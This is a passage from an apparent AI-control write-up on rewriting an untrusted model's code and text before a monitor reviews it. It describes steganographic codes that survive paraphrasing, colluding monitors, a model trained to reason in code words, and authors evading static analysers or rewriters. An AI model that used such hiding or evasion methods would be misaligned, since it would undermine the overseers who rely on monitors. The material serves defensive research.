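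The remedy depends on how the detail was lost. If a rewriter altered a program, running it can reveal the change, but that doesn't help when a paraphraser leaves `--delete` out of a sentence.

### Running both versions

A developer can look for changes in behavior by running the original and rewritten code on the same inputs. Zhu and colleagues did this with each project's own tests and described the two versions as "equivalent modulo the given tests", so the versions could still behave differently on inputs the tests don't cover.

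A project's tests usually compare a program's results with expected answers, so they can miss a silent repair. The fraud check that skips the last transfer in each batch presumably passed its tests, or someone would have fixed it, and the repaired version passes them too. If the developer instead runs both versions on any batch of five transfers, the original checks four and the rewrite checks five. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, and the difference shows an auditor where to look.

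*Differential fuzzing* automates this comparison by generating many inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, applied it to 3,538 Python programs that six language models had simplified or sped up, trying 1,000 or 2,000 inputs on each. The rewrite behaved differently from the original in 26% of cases, ranging from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, even though Dristi and Dwyer had prompted the models to leave code unchanged if they couldn't change it safely.

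Of the 933 rewrites that behaved differently, 202 passed every test supplied with the problem. If all the equivalent rewrites also passed, keeping only rewrites that pass the tests would reduce the share with changed behaviour from 26% to about 7%. More tests didn't help much. A collection with 21 tests per problem missed about 22% of the changed programs, and so did one with three. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests mostly ran the same parts of the code.

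Fuzzing can also miss changes. Suppose a paraphraser changes `amount > 10000` to `amount >= 10000`. The two versions behave differently only when the amount is exactly 10,000. If a fuzzer picks 2,000 whole amounts at random between 1 and a million, the chance that it tries 10,000 is 0.2%. A developer can catch this change by also testing every number that appears in either version, along with the values just above and below each one.

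Writing more tests automatically is only a partial solution. *SemaDiff* (2026) cites evidence that automatically generated tests miss some of the faults introduced when code moves into a new function. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), models wrote new tests after the code changed, and small edits that altered its meaning often went unnoticed. Changing `>` to `>=` is one such edit. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that refactoring tools don't always warn when they change what code does.

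### Repairing rewrites that fail

If a rewrite fails its tests, a model can try to fix it. Cordeiro, Noei and Zou built an agent for this purpose, which they describe in *RefactorAssist* (2026). They had StarCoder2, an open code model, refactor methods and classes from ten Java projects. The agent then worked on the failures:

1. Fixed rules restore deleted import statements, close unmatched brackets and correct obvious mismatches of type.
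2. If the tests still fail, GPT-4o reads the error log and the changes to the code, and explains what went wrong.
3. StarCoder2 revises the code using this explanation.
4. The agent runs the tests again and repeats steps 2 to 4 up to ten times.

| Stage | Refactorings that pass their tests |
| --- | --- |
| First attempt | 68.4% |
| After fixed rules | 80.3% |
| After one round of repair | 85.1% |
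| After three rounds | 89.7% |
| After ten rounds | 93.4% |

In these runs, the repair model also received related files from the project. The final pass rate was slightly higher without those files, at 94.2%. With the explanations, the agent repaired 70.8% of the failures that remained after the fixed rules, compared with 39.7% when it had only the error log and the changes.

These gains probably overstate the benefit to a monitor. Many of the failures were missing imports, incomplete code or inconsistent names, and a monitor might still spot a flaw in code that doesn't compile. Cordeiro checked 300 failures by hand and found that the new code mishandled unusual inputs in only 9% of them. That kind of alteration could hide the payments flaw. The agent also stops as soon as the tests pass, so it leaves any alteration the tests don't cover. And the projects were unusually well tested, with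 at least 1,000 runnable tests each.

A developer also has to decide what to do with outputs whose rewrites never pass. If the monitor received the originals, an author could avoid rewriting by producing code that the rewriter can't handle. Sending them to a person is safer, but if 6% of sound outputs failed, this would more than double the work of a team that already audits 5%.

### Deploying the version that was reviewed

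A developer can avoid a mismatch between the reviewed code and the running code by deploying the rewrite. Any repair the rewriter makes to the fraud check then reaches the payments system, and the monitor has a chance to catch any flaw the rewriter introduces. This works only if the rewrite can do the original's job, which redacted code and commands described in English can't.

The main drawback of running the rewrite instead of the original is that it can introduce errors into sound code. When the original runs, a bad rewrite of sound code causes a false alarm at worst. If 7% of rewrites that pass their tests still behave differently, as in Dristi and Dwyer's data, then about 140 of 2,000 sound programs would no longer do exactly what their author wrote. Some of those changes would be harmless or even improvements, but the monitor couldn't compare the rewrites with the originals.

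Rewriters may also drop a program's safeguards. *REFINE* (2026) checked whether refactored code kept its critical assert and fail calls, which stop a program or a test when something is wrong. Only 57.1% of refactorings did, whichever model wrote them. This measure is rough because a rewrite could replace such a call with something equivalent. Still, a rewriter that removed a safeguard from the payments code could create a vulnerability while trying to prevent collusion.

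The evidence on written answers is mixed. In *Logical AI OS* (2026), models rewrote answers to follow the instructions more closely. Of 60 answers, 57 were usable before rewriting, 36 after a model rewrote the whole answer, and 45 after it changed only the faulty part. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rewriting lowered the share of agents' replies that were unusable from 52% to 36%. The rewriter in that study had the record of the agent's work and could fill in missing details. Both papers tested rewriting meant to improve the text, so rewriting meant to remove an author's style might do worse.

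If the developer deploys the rewritten code, they also have to trust the rewriter not to add sabotage of its own. If they trust only a weaker model to do this, the deployed code may get worse.

### Copying exact strings

The simplest protection against deletion is to keep exact strings away from the paraphraser. For the command `rsync -a --delete src/ /backup/`, the monitor could receive:

```
Description: Synchronises the source folder to the backup
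Program:     rsync
Options:     -a --delete
From:        src/
To:          /backup/
```

A model writes the description, and an ordinary program copies the other fields, which means it won't omit an option or swap two digits of an address. If every command has its own record, two payroll transfers to different machines can't merge into one transfer "with one retry". The program also needs to copy the labels on numbers, because the paraphraser that changed annual expenses to monthly ones kept the figure itself.

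Developers already use similar formats when agents summarise their own work to save space. A prompt in *FOCUS* (2026) tells the agent to copy figures, quotes and names exactly and to give the source of each. One version of the system rejects any summary that doesn't have the four required sections. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a format with a separate table for values the agent will need again. In both cases a model does the copying, so a summary could have every section and still contain wrong figures. A program could check the figures by searching for each one in the original.

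Experiments on agents suggest that keeping text exact can matter more than how much of it is kept. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared ways of shortening an agent's history as it fixed software bugs. Replacing old tool results with a placeholder and leaving everything else untouched mostly matched the success rate with the full history. Summarising the history used about as many tokens but lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. However, almost every method hurt performance on a second set of tasks, which used a command line. An agent can also rerun a command to get a result back, which a monitor reading a finished log usually can't do.

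Somebody has to decide which strings to keep. *What Should a Skill Remember?* (2026) tested different choices on written instructions for agents. Shortened versions that preserved code and function names gave a good balance of quality and cost, while versions that preserved rules and formulas lost quality when applied to every task. A monitor needs the details that would reveal the flaws it checks for. In commands, these are probably options, paths, addresses and limits.

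The drawback is that text copied exactly for the monitor keeps any signal it contains. A developer can reduce this risk by copying only strings that existed before the author started work, such as the addresses of company machines, and replacing names the author invented with consistent placeholders. The author can still signal through the choice of which existing strings to use.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues told their milder paraphraser to keep all details, preserve the order of steps and not shorten anything. It damaged far fewer loan summaries than the aggressive one, but it had the same drawback of leaving more of the planted codes readable. The table shows how accurately a model trained on each code could still decode it, where 50% is chance.

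| How the code worked | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The aggressive paraphraser damaged the content more than the mild one did, and it gave some extra protection against codes in formatting and word choice but almost none against codes in the meaning. A program that put all headings and lists into one format should remove the first two codes without changing the content. The developer could then use the mild paraphraser for the rest.

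### Choosing rules that stay readable

When a rewrite keeps all the details but makes them harder to use, a developer should choose a gentler rewrite where possible. For example, reformatting code made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, while confusing new names cut its success by almost two-thirds.

Anyone writing rewrite rules should also test each rule on the monitor they plan to use. One of Zhu and colleagues' structural edits lowered Claude Sonnet 5's success to zero, which an average over several models would have hidden. Keeping connected function calls in the same file may also help, since separating them misled the agent in the Mongoose library.

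A rule may have little effect on the monitor's accuracy only because it changes very little. Reformatting, for example, leaves the author's choice of algorithm and order of steps unchanged, so a monitor could still recognise the author by them. A smaller loss of accuracy is a reason to prefer one rule over another only if both reduce the monitor's leniency by a similar amount.

### Informing one reader or depriving another

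Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose a way to measure hidden content that also helps in judging a rewrite. They compare two readers of a text Z: the *receiver*, who knows the code, and an outside reader of similar ability who doesn't. The *steganographic gap* is the difference in how much usable information the text gives them about some question Y:

gap = I(Z → Y) for the receiver − I(Z → Y) for the outside reader

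Both terms also depend on X, which is what the readers know without the text. If success means answering correctly, the gap is in percentage points of accuracy. Dividing the gap by the receiver's term gives the share of the receiver's usable information that the outside reader can't get.

The researchers tested this on puzzles about tracking a coin through a series of flips. They trained a small model to write "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails in its reasoning. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 points. The normalised gap of 92% implies that it raised the accuracy of a model that hadn't learned the code words by only about 4 points.

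A rewrite can close the gap by informing the outside reader or by depriving the receiver. In the ideal case, the gains in accuracy would be:

| Rewrite | Receiver | Outside reader | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52 points | 4 points | 48 points |
| Informs the outside reader | 52 points | 52 points | 0 |
| Deprives the receiver | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |

The gap is zero in the last two rows, but the text in the last row is nearly useless to everyone. A developer who judged rewrites by the gap alone could therefore choose one that destroys the evidence.

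To avoid this, the researchers trained a paraphraser with two main rewards. One favoured paraphrases that helped both readers equally. The other penalised the paraphraser whenever the receiver answered correctly from the original but wrongly from the paraphrase. The trained paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by helping the outside reader, while the receiver did about as well as before. A second paraphraser, trained without the reward for closing the gap, didn't achieve this. It could have left "Sun" and "Moon" in place without penalty, since the receiver could already read them.

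This experiment was much simpler than code review. The paraphraser and both readers were models with about 3 billion parameters, there were only four code words, and the answer was always heads or tails. The researchers also had the correct answer to every puzzle and a receiver that they knew used the code. To train a paraphraser this way for code review, a developer would need many outputs with known flaws and a monitor known to collude, perhaps one deliberately trained to. Even then, the paraphraser would learn to preserve only what the training questions required, so it could drop a detail that reveals some other kind of flaw without affecting its reward.

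The measurement can also go wrong if the outside reader doesn't respond. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to reason in a cipher wrote the text. The normalised gap was 20% with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the outside reader and 100% with GPT-5. GPT-5 often returned an empty response to the enciphered text, so the larger gap doesn't show that it couldn't read the cipher.

Informing the outside reader doesn't by itself stop collusion. If a paraphraser turns a secret request to pass some code into plain English, an honest reader can report it, but a colluding monitor can still follow it. For an untrusted monitor, the rewrite has to remove the signal but keep the evidence of the flaw. The signal and the flaw are different questions Y in the formula, so a developer would have to measure the usable information about each one separately.

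### A second check on the original

A developer can supplement a monitor that reads only rewrites with a tool that checks the original and can't collude. One such tool is a *static analyser*, which looks for known patterns of error in code without running it. A hidden message to another model doesn't affect the analyser's rules, but an author who knows the rules can still write code that evades them. Many analysers also let a comment in the code switch off a warning, so the developer should disable that feature.

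Cordeiro and colleagues note that noisy alerts, false positives and time-consuming configuration limit the use of analysers, and that developers often ignore or suppress the warnings.

An analyser working from general rules would also miss the payments flaw, because only the comment shows that the comparison is wrong. The loop that skips the last transfer is wrong because of what the program is for, and the same loop might be correct in another program. Somebody has to state the requirement in a form the tool can check.

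The important details in commands are often easy to keep. Before the paraphraser runs, a short program can check the exact text and flag every use of `--delete`, or any transfer to an address that isn't on the approved list. Such rules only cover dangers that someone thought of in advance.

The second check's benefit depends on which flaws it catches. Suppose a tool catches 20% of flaws, independently of the monitor, and wrongly flags 3% of sound outputs. Adding it to a monitor that catches 57% of flaws after rewriting raises detection to 66%, but also raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 8%. Under the normal model used earlier, lowering the monitor's threshold to reach the same false positive rate without the tool would detect 64% of flaws, so the tool adds only about two percentage points.

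A more specialised tool could do better. If it caught half of the flaws whose details the rewriter deletes, and no others, it would find only 10% of all flaws. But it would raise the combined detection rate from 57% to 66–67%, because the monitor finds almost none of those flaws. For instance, if the redactor hides numbers, the tool would help most by checking the original against rules about numerical limits.
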